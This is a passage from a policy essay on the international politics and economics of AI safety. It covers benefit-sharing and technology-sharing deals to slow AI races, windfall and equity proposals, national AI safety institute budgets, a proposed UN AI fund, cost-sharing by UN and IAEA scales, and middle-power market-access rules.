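*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) argues that trading access to AI for restraint could serve American strategic interests. The United States could offer money, monitored use of its best models, military protection or a say in decisions about new systems. In return, allies could adopt safety rules and stop dangerous models from spreading, and a rival could give up its most dangerous projects. If the United States then had a secure lead, it could slow down for safety work. A country that accepted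 the offer would get many of the benefits of advanced AI without paying to develop it.

Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the relative strength of the two countries. Cheap medical AI is a benefit, while a copy of a frontier model or a veto over its use is power. A small country might adopt safety rules in return for benefits alone. China would probably want some power before it stopped frontier development, since it would otherwise have to trust the United States not to exploit its advantage. That would make a deal with China, the most valuable one, the hardest for an American government to offer.

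Conditional offers can also backfire. If countries expect payment for slowing down, some may speed up first to have more to bargain with.

### Sharing older discoveries to prevent a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary paper, models a leader that shares some of its technology with a follower that agrees not to compete. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

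In the model, two countries are trying to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. In each period a country can pay 1 to do research. The research may produce a useful discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Neither country knows how many discoveries the breakthrough requires.

Under the agreement, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower does research or the leader stops sharing, both go back to pursuing their own interests, which usually means racing.

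The numbers in one of the paper's examples show why a follower might agree, although the following calculation is not in the paper. Each discovery the follower acquires is worth 0.45 a period to it, or about 8.6 in total with a discount of 5% a period. Research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, so its expected value is about 3.4. Research costs 1, and the follower can expect a further 0.25 in harm from its own accidents. Research would therefore be worthwhile even for a follower with no chance of reaching the breakthrough first. With the agreement, the follower gives up that chance, but it gets discoveries almost as often and avoids the 1.25 in spending and expected harm.

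Every shared discovery harms the leader as much as it benefits the follower, because the leader loses part of its advantage. But the leader gains in other ways, since it is certain to reach the breakthrough first and the follower's research no longer causes accidents.

In this example, the agreement works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It does not occur when small advances are worth less, because a follower that is far enough behind will then accept a deal or give up without one. It also does not occur when small advances are worth so much that no gap makes a deal possible.

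Raising the stakes can make agreement easier. In the example, losing the race lowers a country's payoff by 4 each period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the follower would be willing to stop at any gap, but the leader would no longer be worried enough to share.

The agreement can survive if one country cannot see what the other is doing. A follower that could do research in secret may still prefer not to, if the breakthrough is distant or accidents would be very harmful. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over one discovery on each of a series of fixed dates. This works for some values of the model's parameters, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to hand over, and the follower cannot distinguish that from cheating. Stafford and Trager test each kind of secrecy separately, so they don't show that an agreement would last if neither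 country could observe the other.

The model is hard to apply to real countries because nobody can count discoveries this way. But it suggests that India, which has no frontier developer, has less bargaining power than China, which is months behind the United States. It also suggests that the United States has the most reason to offer China a deal when China is close behind, which is when American politicians are least likely to want to share.

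### Claims on future profits

A country may care less about losing a race if it will receive part of the winner's earnings. *The Windfall Clause*, a proposal by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe sets the threshold at 1% of world output, now about $1.2 trillion a year, in a Future of Life Institute interview (*Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*). If a company earned $3 trillion in a year and had promised 20% of everything above the threshold, it would owe about $360 billion, or roughly $45 per person worldwide.

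Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the earlier example of that model, the leader was ahead by 0.2, enmity was 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 60%. Now suppose that both sides promise to give away half of the prize, and that each values the donated half at 80% of what it would be worth to keep. By the paper's formula, enmity in effect falls to

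0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.28

The leader's safety level, which is its lead divided by this number, rises from 0.4 to 0.72, so the chance of disaster drops to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the other side's from 0.20 to 0.47, because the lower chance of disaster more than makes up for the smaller prize.

Bova and colleagues find that companies have the most to gain from such a promise when competition is most dangerous. They suggest it should take effect only after every competitor has signed. Their model is about companies, but the same reasoning could apply to two governments that agreed to share the winner's profits. The original clause would give the money to good causes whether or not a country had shown restraint, so it would make losing less painful without rewarding any government for stopping.

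*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. In one version, a single foreign country could own up to about 20% of a company. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with more votes. Influence over the company would therefore be partly a reward for accepting safety rules.

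A poor country could afford few of these shares, though. A 1% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $10 billion, which is about 8% of Ethiopia's yearly output but only 0.05% of China's. Bostrom acknowledges that people in lower-income countries would each have very little influence, but replies that they would have even less in a project that the United States owned alone. Charities or development banks could buy shares for them. A leading government could also give shares, as a side payment, to a country that accepted limits on its AI development.

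Bostrom describes open investment as "basically the status quo" and does not claim great confidence in it. Investors abroad can already buy shares in several companies that build or finance frontier AI. The proposal would add stronger protection for foreign owners and a deliberate effort to spread ownership.

### What access might be worth

AI could bring very large benefits to lower-income countries if it greatly speeds up economic growth. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a study by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that each year of faster adoption would be worth $42.6 trillion in today's terms, more than a third of a year's world output. That is about $7,900 for each of the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, nearly twice their average yearly income.

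In the study's main scenario, machines take over almost all economic tasks in the leading economies within 15 years, and growth there rises to 18% a year. Lower-income countries follow the same path ten years later. The study compares their incomes over 25 years with and without the delay, discounting future income at 4% a year. By the end of that period, people in these countries earn about a fifth of what they would have earned if they had adopted AI immediately.

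The full ten-year delay costs $1.2 quadrillion, nearly three times as much as ten years at $42.6 trillion each. The $42.6 trillion seems to be the value of shortening the delay from ten years to nine. Each further year cut from the delay would be worth more, because a country that starts earlier has longer to grow at the highest rates.

The study estimates the value of using AI in production, which requires more than access to models. Its example is a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker earns $65,000, the robot saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker earns $2,000, it loses $48,000. Free use of the best model would not change these figures, nor would it provide reliable electricity or cheap loans to buy machines.

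A more cautious estimate is possible with two invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI transforms economies as the study assumes, and that an offer of access would bring adoption forward by only one month. Its expected value is then

$42.6 trillion × 10% / 12 = $355 billion

If countries gained in proportion to their economic output, India would gain about $62 billion and Ethiopia about $2 billion. These would be one-time gains, but they are still large for countries that would have to give up little. By comparison, the Multilateral Fund has spent $4.5 billion on protecting the ozone layer across all the countries it helps.

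The value could also be close to zero. The study acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth, and that its argument is much weaker if robots cannot do most physical work. The $42.6 trillion estimate may instead be too low if poor countries never complete the transition, since the study assumes that they eventually do. Most of the uncertainty is about whether rapid growth happens at all, so the estimate is best read as the value in one optimistic scenario.

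The estimate leaves out China, which the study treats as a leading economy. China has its own models and many of the factories that would use them, so access to American systems would be worth much less to it per person than to India or Ethiopia. Offering access is therefore a better way to bring many countries into a safety agreement than to get China to pause.

### Strengthening a rival

Chips and models given to a rival as a reward can also help it compete, and extra resources can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Under Stafford and Trager's agreement, the leader hands over old discoveries at the pace of its own progress, so the follower never gets closer. If the leader shared faster, the follower would have a better chance of winning and more reason to start racing again.

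Helping a country catch up could also lead it to use a dangerous system sooner. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when two rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Justen replies that a leading country could limit what it shares in many ways. It could offer models that are one to three generations old, or narrow ones that design medicines but can't write software. It could keep the models on its own computers, monitor how customers use them and limit how fast they run. It could rent out computing power for running existing models but forbid its use for training new ones. Dennis and colleagues add that cloud companies could classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

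These limits make the offer less dangerous but also less valuable. A government that can already download a good model for free will not give up much for an old, restricted one. The offer is worth most when the leader has AI that others can't get elsewhere, but that AI is usually also the most dangerous in the wrong hands.

Nuclear history gives some support to both sides. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members promised to share peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The countries without weapons insisted on the promise of civilian help before accepting the treaty, which suggests that the promise mattered to them.

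But some of the studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of these studies also finds that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require that recipients join non-proliferation agreements. Giving countries AI help without firm conditions is probably risky too. The evidence can't show how much the treaty itself achieved, because countries that never wanted a bomb were also more willing to sign, and military alliances discouraged others from seeking one.

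### Promises the leader may not keep

If the leading country promises to share its future wealth, other countries can't be sure it will keep that promise once it is rich and powerful. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon in 1995 and Robert Powell in 2006 used it to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off. A country that is getting stronger can't guarantee that it won't use its strength against a rival later, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

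Suppose a follower's chance of winning the AI race is worth $30 billion to it now. If it stopped for five years, it would fall so far behind that racing would be worth only $5 billion in today's terms. The leader could then cut its remaining payments to a total of $5 billion without causing a race. If the leader can pay at most $15 billion during those five years, the follower can count on only $20 billion. That is less than the $30 billion it expects from racing, so it keeps racing, even if the leader sincerely promised $50 billion and expected to be able to afford it.

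If the leader pays everything at the start, the follower could take the money and continue the race. Stafford and Trager find that regular payments can break down too. The follower expects the leader to stop paying once the gap is wide enough, so it plans to start racing shortly before that. The leader expects this and stops paying earlier, and so on back to the first payment. Payments are more likely to last when discoveries are slow, because the follower then can't tell when the payments are about to end.

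When the leader shares technology, the follower can still return to the race if the sharing stops, as long as the gap between them has stayed the same. Paying the follower money has an advantage if the agreement holds, because the follower falls further behind and a later race becomes less likely. Some cases in the model allow only payments of money, some allow only an exchange of technology, and some allow either.

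Justen suggests other ways to make promises believable. China could halt a programme without dismantling it, then restart it if the United States broke its word. Both countries could place valuable assets with a third party, which would hand over the assets of whichever country cheated. Bostrom would put some of a company's data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort. Technical controls could also let a group of countries disable important hardware together.

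All of these depend on the leader still having something to lose. Justen concedes that a country with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break almost any agreement without serious consequences. Stafford and Trager's model does not solve this problem, because it ends when one country reaches the breakthrough. As its reward, the follower keeps the benefit of the discoveries it received before then, but it receives no new ones and also suffers the harm of having lost.

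Companies' promises to share profits can weaken as the sums grow. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues report that by January 2025 the company was planning to drop this structure to attract investment. A follower would therefore be wise to value benefits received during the agreement much more than a share of profits that may come afterwards.

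### Conditions and dependence

Access to AI can give the provider power over the recipient. A government that runs its tax system and hospitals on a foreign model would find it hard to refuse the provider's later demands. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading country could introduce new export controls so that it can offer to lift them. The recipient would then have to agree to restraint to get something it could previously have bought.

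In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) doubt that most current plans would make the world more equal. They point to two earlier disappointments. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually not received the promised share of the resulting products. Governments also declared that space exploration should benefit everyone, yet most of the gains went to a few powers. Because the United States and China now use AI to compete for influence, countries that accept help from one may have to give up help from the other.

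One reply is that countries without frontier AI will depend on foreign companies anyway, and an agreement could at least give them rights that ordinary customers lack. A provider could promise a year's notice before ending access, or let an independent panel decide whether the recipient had broken the safety conditions. The recipient could also keep a slightly older model on its own computers for essential services. The provider would give up some control, but much less than if it handed over its newest model.

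Some recipients can bargain for better terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India could use the size of its market to obtain both frontier systems and help building its own. Ethiopia has no such advantage and would do better to negotiate as part of a group. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries combine financial redistribution, technology transfer and limits on dangerous capabilities in one system. Such a system could help smaller countries if they took part in writing the limits.

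Recipients would still depend somewhat on the giver, because a conditional offer works only if the giver can withdraw it. The conditions should therefore be narrow and clearly connected to safety, such as a rule against training dangerous models. Requiring recipients to buy one country's chips or support it in unrelated disputes would give them good reason to see the whole agreement as a means of control.

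### Cash, hosted access, defensive systems and equity

The table compares four possible payments. Hosted access means the use of a model that stays on the provider's computers.

| Payment | Can the giver withdraw it? | Can the recipient misuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Only payments not yet made | Easily, because cash can buy chips |
| Hosted access | Yes, at once | To some extent, but the provider can watch for misuse and block it |
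| Narrow defensive systems | Not once the recipient has a copy, though updates can stop | Less easily, if the system has only one use |
| Equity | With difficulty, unless the host government seizes the shares or blocks dividends | Dividends can buy chips, and votes can weaken safety policy |

Hosted access is the easiest kind to make conditional, and it suits countries that mainly want to use AI. But a government can lose this access overnight, so it would be unwise to accept nothing else in return for closing a programme that would take years to rebuild.

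Narrow defensive systems may be the best first offer between rivals. Software that finds security flaws or detects new diseases also protects the country that gives it away, so the giver has less reason to withdraw it. The United States already shares data with China on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. But a missile shield could make its owner more willing to attack, and a tool that finds flaws in order to repair them can also help someone exploit them.

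Of the four, only equity automatically gains value as the leader succeeds, so it suits a country that gives up its own chance of winning. It is also the most exposed to the commitment problem, because most of its value would arrive after the leader had won. Cash paid in instalments is safer for the recipient, and the giver can make each instalment depend on an inspection. A deal with China could combine defensive systems at the start, cash after each successful inspection, and shares held in a third country.

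## Public money for AI safety and the proposed United Nations fund

Governments already spend some money on AI safety, mostly through small national bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. The published figures don't show that the richest countries have the largest budgets for their size, but there are too few figures to settle whether income determines how much a country spends.

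### National budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest regular budget among the bodies compared here. The British science department allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to continue its existing work (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the additional money were spread over three years, the institute would have about £100 million a year.

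The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST officials put CAISI's current budget at $11 million. For 2027, the administration has requested $28 million for CAISI (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026), although it wants to cut NIST's total budget by more than half.

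Some members of Congress want to spend more. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but that he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre needed.

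Japan's AI Safety Institute received ¥380 million in a supplementary budget for 2024 and had 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere. The supplementary budget for 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, according to a plan from Japan's Cabinet Office, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). This one-off sum pays for testing tools, computing power and research on robots that work alongside people. The prime minister wants the institute to have 200 staff, like Britain's, but the plan's timetable provides for only 100 within three years.

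South Korea budgeted ₩7.2 billion to run its institute in 2025 and another ₩11.6 billion for research on safety technology, according to ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?* (2025).

The table converts these budgets to dollars. The pound rate comes from CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, the won rate from The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026), and the yen rate from the Japanese plan. The last two columns use rounded 2025 figures for each country's population and output.

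| Country | Budget used | Dollars | Per person | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Planned for 2026/27, without the extra £120 million | $80 million | $1.16 | 0.0020% |
| Japan | One-off sum in the 2025 supplementary budget | $59 million | 48 cents | 0.0014% |
| South Korea | Running the institute in 2025 | $5.5 million | 11 cents | 0.0003% |
| United States | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 3 cents | 0.00003% |
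| Singapore | – | – | – | – |
| India | – | – | – | – |
| China | – | – | – | – |
| Rwanda | – | – | – | – |

The last four countries do not appear to publish a separate budget for an AI safety body, so a blank does not mean they spend nothing. Singapore, for example, is putting more than S$1 billion ($786 million) into public AI research between 2025 and 2030, according to CNA's *Singapore to invest more than S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026). That averages $157 million a year, nearly twice the budget of Britain's institute, but responsible AI is only one of many kinds of research and training the plan covers.

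### Whether income explains the pattern

The United States is the richest of the four countries with figures and spends the least per person. Britain's output per person is less than two-thirds of America's, yet it spends about 40 times as much per person on its institute. The $28 million request would raise American spending to about 8 cents per person, and $100 million would raise it to about 29 cents, a quarter of the British amount.

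These figures don't disprove the income explanation either. All four countries are rich, while the explanation is mainly about how rich countries differ from poorer ones, and the table has no figures for poorer countries. Four countries are also too few to separate the effect of income from other influences on a budget, such as a prime minister's interest in the subject.

Company spending is also missing, including the cost of delay. The leading American developers themselves pay for a great deal of safety research and testing. Counting all American safety investment could put the United States well ahead of Britain. Chinese companies' spending is equally hard to see.

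The bodies also do different jobs. Besides testing models for dangerous abilities, CAISI would use its larger budget to promote the adoption of American AI abroad. Japan's institute has mostly written guidelines for companies. South Korea's figure would rise from $5.5 million to about $14 million, or 27 cents per person, if it included the separate research programme. Britain's would more than double in a single year if it included the £165 million the government has promised for protection against biological threats.

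Britain's spending is an example of an external benefit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses in their recent models, and credited CAISI with none. British taxpayers are therefore paying for work that protects American users of American products. Unlike in the earlier examples of free riding, a smaller country is doing some of the work for a larger one, although the two governments have agreed to share research and testing.

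More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. Transformer reports that CAISI has a capable technical team, but that developers and other agencies have no legal duty to listen to it. In 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and the administration later stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

Low safety spending in Japan and South Korea seems to reflect priorities more than ability to pay. For fiscal 2026, Japan set aside ¥502.7 billion for AI, of which only ¥1.1 billion, about 0.2%, was for AI governance, according to the Cabinet Office's budget summary, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. One programme to build AI models for robots gets ¥387.3 billion. Adding the one-off ¥8.8 billion for the safety institute would raise the share for safety and governance to about 2%. South Korea's science ministry will spend ₩9.4 trillion on AI in 2027, The Korea Times reports.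 The ₩18.8 billion for safety in 2025 was also about 0.2% of that amount.

All these budgets are tiny compared with the spending Jones's calculations could justify. One per cent of American output is about 30,000 times what CAISI receives.

### Chinese safety research

Published research gives some idea of how much safety work China does, even without a budget figure. Concordia AI, a research group, found in its 2026 report that the number of frontier AI safety papers published in China each month rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026 (discussed in Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Concordia also found that as AI agents became more common, Chinese concern shifted from what AI systems might say to what they might do.

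Rising income cannot explain much of this growth, because Chinese incomes rose by only a few per cent over the same period. New risks, official interest or better career prospects for safety researchers are more likely causes. But the number of papers is a poor measure of spending, because a short paper by two students counts as much as a large experiment, and a company may spend heavily on security without publishing anything.

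Research may also have little effect on what developers do. Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any of their releases in the previous year. The other five may have tested their models privately, but foreign governments cannot assume they did. A joint fund could pay for tests if money is the obstacle, but Thorbecke thinks the Chinese government should demand better practice from its own companies before trying to set global rules.

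Thorbecke also opposes offering China chips or lower tariffs in return for safety promises. Talks about catastrophic risks, in Thorbecke's view, should stay separate from the rest of the economic contest and should let each country see what the other fears and is doing about it. This would protect the talks from the next trade dispute and help with a Chinese suspicion, which Thorbecke describes, that Washington may use safety as another reason to contain China. But openness alone may not persuade a government that expects to lose from holding back. Money for joint testing could serve as a side payment to such a government, and would be less exposed to trade disputes than chips or tariff cuts.

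### Countries that cannot test a frontier model

At the United Nations in September 2026, Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, argued that most states cannot assess a frontier model and will not be able to for years. Nsengiyumva said that including them in negotiations without giving them this ability would be "ceremonial". The Rwandan news site KT Press reports that Nsengiyumva offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a regional host for shared testing, where experts would help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems.

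Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that the country's AI safety institute had lacked the staff, money and equipment to build its own testing tools or run its own evaluations. The institute had relied on the work of other national laboratories and outside companies. If one of the world's largest economies had this difficulty, a country as small as Rwanda could hardly build a full testing institute alone.

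Countries could manage the cost more easily by sharing it. If Rwanda spent the same share of its roughly $15 billion output as Britain spends on its AI safety institute, it would have about $300,000 a year, enough for a few engineers but not much computing power. All of Africa, with an output of roughly $2.8 trillion, would have about $56 million, or about 70% of the British institute's regular budget. India, whose economy is about as large as Britain's, could match the British budget by itself.

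Nsengiyumva did not name a sum or ask other countries for a particular contribution. A testing centre would also need access to the models, which money doesn't guarantee. Britain's institute has early access to leading models because developers have agreed to give it, and Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in 2025. Without such an agreement, an African centre could test products already on sale, but it could not examine a model before its release.

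The centre's main benefit would probably be local. Nsengiyumva pointed out that people and conditions differ between countries, so a system tested in California may fail in Kigali. A hospital would want to know whether a model understands Kinyarwanda before using it with patients. These tests would do little to stop a developer on another continent from losing control of a system. But some results would help everyone, because a weakness that appears in one language may reveal a general fault. Richer countries would have a selfish reason to pay for that part of the work.

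At the same discussion, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, wanted African countries to be able to make meaningful choices about the systems they use without each building a frontier model. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador, said that developers should be responsible when things go wrong. If developers had to pay for independent tests, poor countries would not have to choose between paying for them and going without. A regional centre could then charge developers for its work, as long as they could not choose which tests it ran.

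### The proposed United Nations fund

António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, called for a $3 billion global AI fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The fund would help developing countries build basic AI capacity by paying for skills, data, affordable computing power and what Guterres called inclusive ecosystems, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

Safety is not among these purposes. Guterres said in the same speech that AI must be safe for everyone, but he connected common safety measures with the new UN scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI governance, not with the fund. Some of the spending could still improve safety. An engineer who learns to build AI systems can also learn to test them, and a government with its own computers can examine a model without relying on the developer. As with any unconditional aid, though, recipients could also use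 the same skills and computers to build more capable systems.

The proposed $3 billion fund is large compared with existing safety budgets. If governments reserved only 5% of it for testing, that $150 million would cover nearly two years of the British institute's regular budget. But the fund would serve 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, which comes to about 56 cents each, and it would also have to pay for training and computers.

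No government appears to have announced a pledge to the fund by early December 2026. Guterres described the target as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue and said the spread of AI would benefit the companies that build it, which is an argument for asking them to contribute. But the proposal assigns no share to any company or country, so each can wait for the others to contribute, as with the climate finance goal.

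Developing countries would find it hard to fill the gap themselves. Grigorian (2026) notes in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves many of their governments little room for expensive AI policies. Grigorian recommends better governance and conditions that help businesses use AI. This is sensible advice for economic growth, but a government that follows it will rely even more on foreign systems, so it will matter more who tests them.

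A second proposal would need much less money. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay (2026) call for a trust fund to help poorly funded governments, researchers and civil society groups take part in UN discussions. They compare it to the fund that supports the UN's climate science panel, but name no amount. About 170 countries attended the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Paying for travel and expert advice would help poorer countries influence rules that will affect them, though it would not directly make any model safer.

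### Bills based on national income

The UN receives some voluntary contributions, but its members must pay for its regular budget through assessed contributions. The General Assembly sets each member's share for three years at a time, based mainly on the country's average national income in earlier years.

Countries with an income per person below the world average get a discount:

discount = 80% × (world average − country's income) / world average

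India's income per person, $2,760 in the latest figures, is about 81% below the world average, so its discount is about 64%. This reduces its 3.3% share of world output to a UN share of about 1.2%, close to the actual 1.1%. The UN uses older income figures and also adjusts for foreign debt.

Shares are then capped at 22%, which benefits only the United States. The cap is 0.01% for each of the least developed countries, a UN category that includes Ethiopia. The other members make up the difference.

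Suppose governments created an AI safety fund of $1 billion a year and divided the cost by the UN scale for 2025–27. Five of the bills would be:

| Country | UN share | Yearly payment | Per person | Per $1 million of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | $220 million | 64 cents | $7.10 |
| China | 20.0% | $200 million | 14 cents | $10.30 |
| Britain | 4.0% | $40 million | 57 cents | $10.00 |
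| India | 1.1% | $11 million | 0.8 cents | $2.80 |
| Ethiopia | 0.01% | $100,000 | 0.07 cents | $0.80 |

The scale is generous to India and Ethiopia but not to China. China would pay less per person than the United States but more in proportion to its economy, because it gets almost no discount and the US share is capped at 22%. In the earlier estimates of willingness to pay, a country with China's proportions would spend between about 31% and 72% as much as the richer country, but under the UN scale it would pay 91% as much. China might still agree if it wanted equal influence over the fund, but its government could fairly object that the limit favours the richest member.

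The American payment would be 22 times CAISI's current budget, so Congress might well refuse it. Even an obligation to pay wouldn't guarantee payment, since the United States has a long history of paying its UN dues late. A member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' contributions, but that is a weak threat against a country whose influence doesn't depend on one vote.

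The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a similar system to pay for its nuclear inspections, known as safeguards, which have recently cost its regular budget roughly €160 million a year. Members pay according to a scale adapted from the UN's, whether or not they have any reactors, and the United States pays about a quarter. A country's bill depends on its income, not on how many inspections it receives. An AI agency could likewise use money from all its members to inspect data centres in two or three countries.

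For decades the IAEA also charged its poorer members less for safeguards, a practice it called shielding, and richer members covered the difference. With a hypothetical 50% discount, a poorer member whose normal share was 1% of a €160 million budget would pay €0.8 million instead of €1.6 million. The argument for shielding was that safeguards protected everyone, while many poorer members had joined mainly for help with medicine, farming and energy. In the early 2000s the members agreed to phase out shielding, which suggests that a temporary concession can end as countries grow richer. The ozone treaty's division of countries, by contrast, has hardly changed.

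The IAEA funds most of its technical help to developing countries with voluntary contributions, but it funds safeguards with compulsory ones. Developing countries have long complained that this makes the richer members' priority more secure than their own. An AI agency would repeat the problem if it funded inspections with compulsory contributions and skills and computing with voluntary ones. Governments could avoid this by funding both from a single budget of compulsory contributions, or by making part of the money for skills and computing as dependable as the money for inspections.

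### Middle powers and the Manchester Compact

Countries without frontier developers could also pressure the companies directly. In a commentary summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union act together. These countries would let companies sell AI in their combined markets only after pre-release testing and independent audits. They would also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and run a common system for reporting incidents.

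A joint market gives each country more influence than it has alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the required tests and delays would cost a developer $3 billion a year, and the developer earns $1 billion a year in each of ten countries. It would leave a single country rather than accept the rules, but if four or more countries acted together, complying would cost it less than leaving them all. A country that stayed out could keep getting the newest models without waiting for the tests, so the group would need enough members from the start.

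LaForge and Orr do not ask governments for a specific sum. If Japan, India and South Korea each contributed the share of output that Britain spends on its institute, they would raise about $200 million a year. The larger burden would probably be indirect, because developers might raise their prices or release products later in these markets, and poorer countries would find it harder to wait for useful systems. The group could reduce that burden by accepting one shared test, so that a company would not need separate approval from every member.

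A more serious limit of market-access rules is that they apply only when a company sells a product, and a dangerous system might cause harm inside the company before it goes on sale. The middle powers could demand audits of internal systems as a condition of selling anything, but they would depend on the American and Chinese governments to allow the audits. Models that anyone can download would also be hard to keep out. The proposal is therefore better suited to making companies test their products than to enforcing a pause.

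LaForge and Orr want the group to agree on its demands before the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have supported closer coordination and an international AI agency, but that is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to close a market or contribute money.

Britain will try to involve the great powers through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. The prime minister's office announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" on AI in *We need to draw a line in the sand* on November 30, 2026. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not financial contributions.

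The United States, China and India are G20 members, and the African Union represents countries such as Rwanda that don't have their own seats. Independent checks will still cost money, and only a few governments could afford to check frontier models on their own. Britain could offer to share its institute's results and train foreign testers, which would cost much less than building new institutes. But a country that had to rely entirely on British tests would still have the problem Nsengiyumva described.
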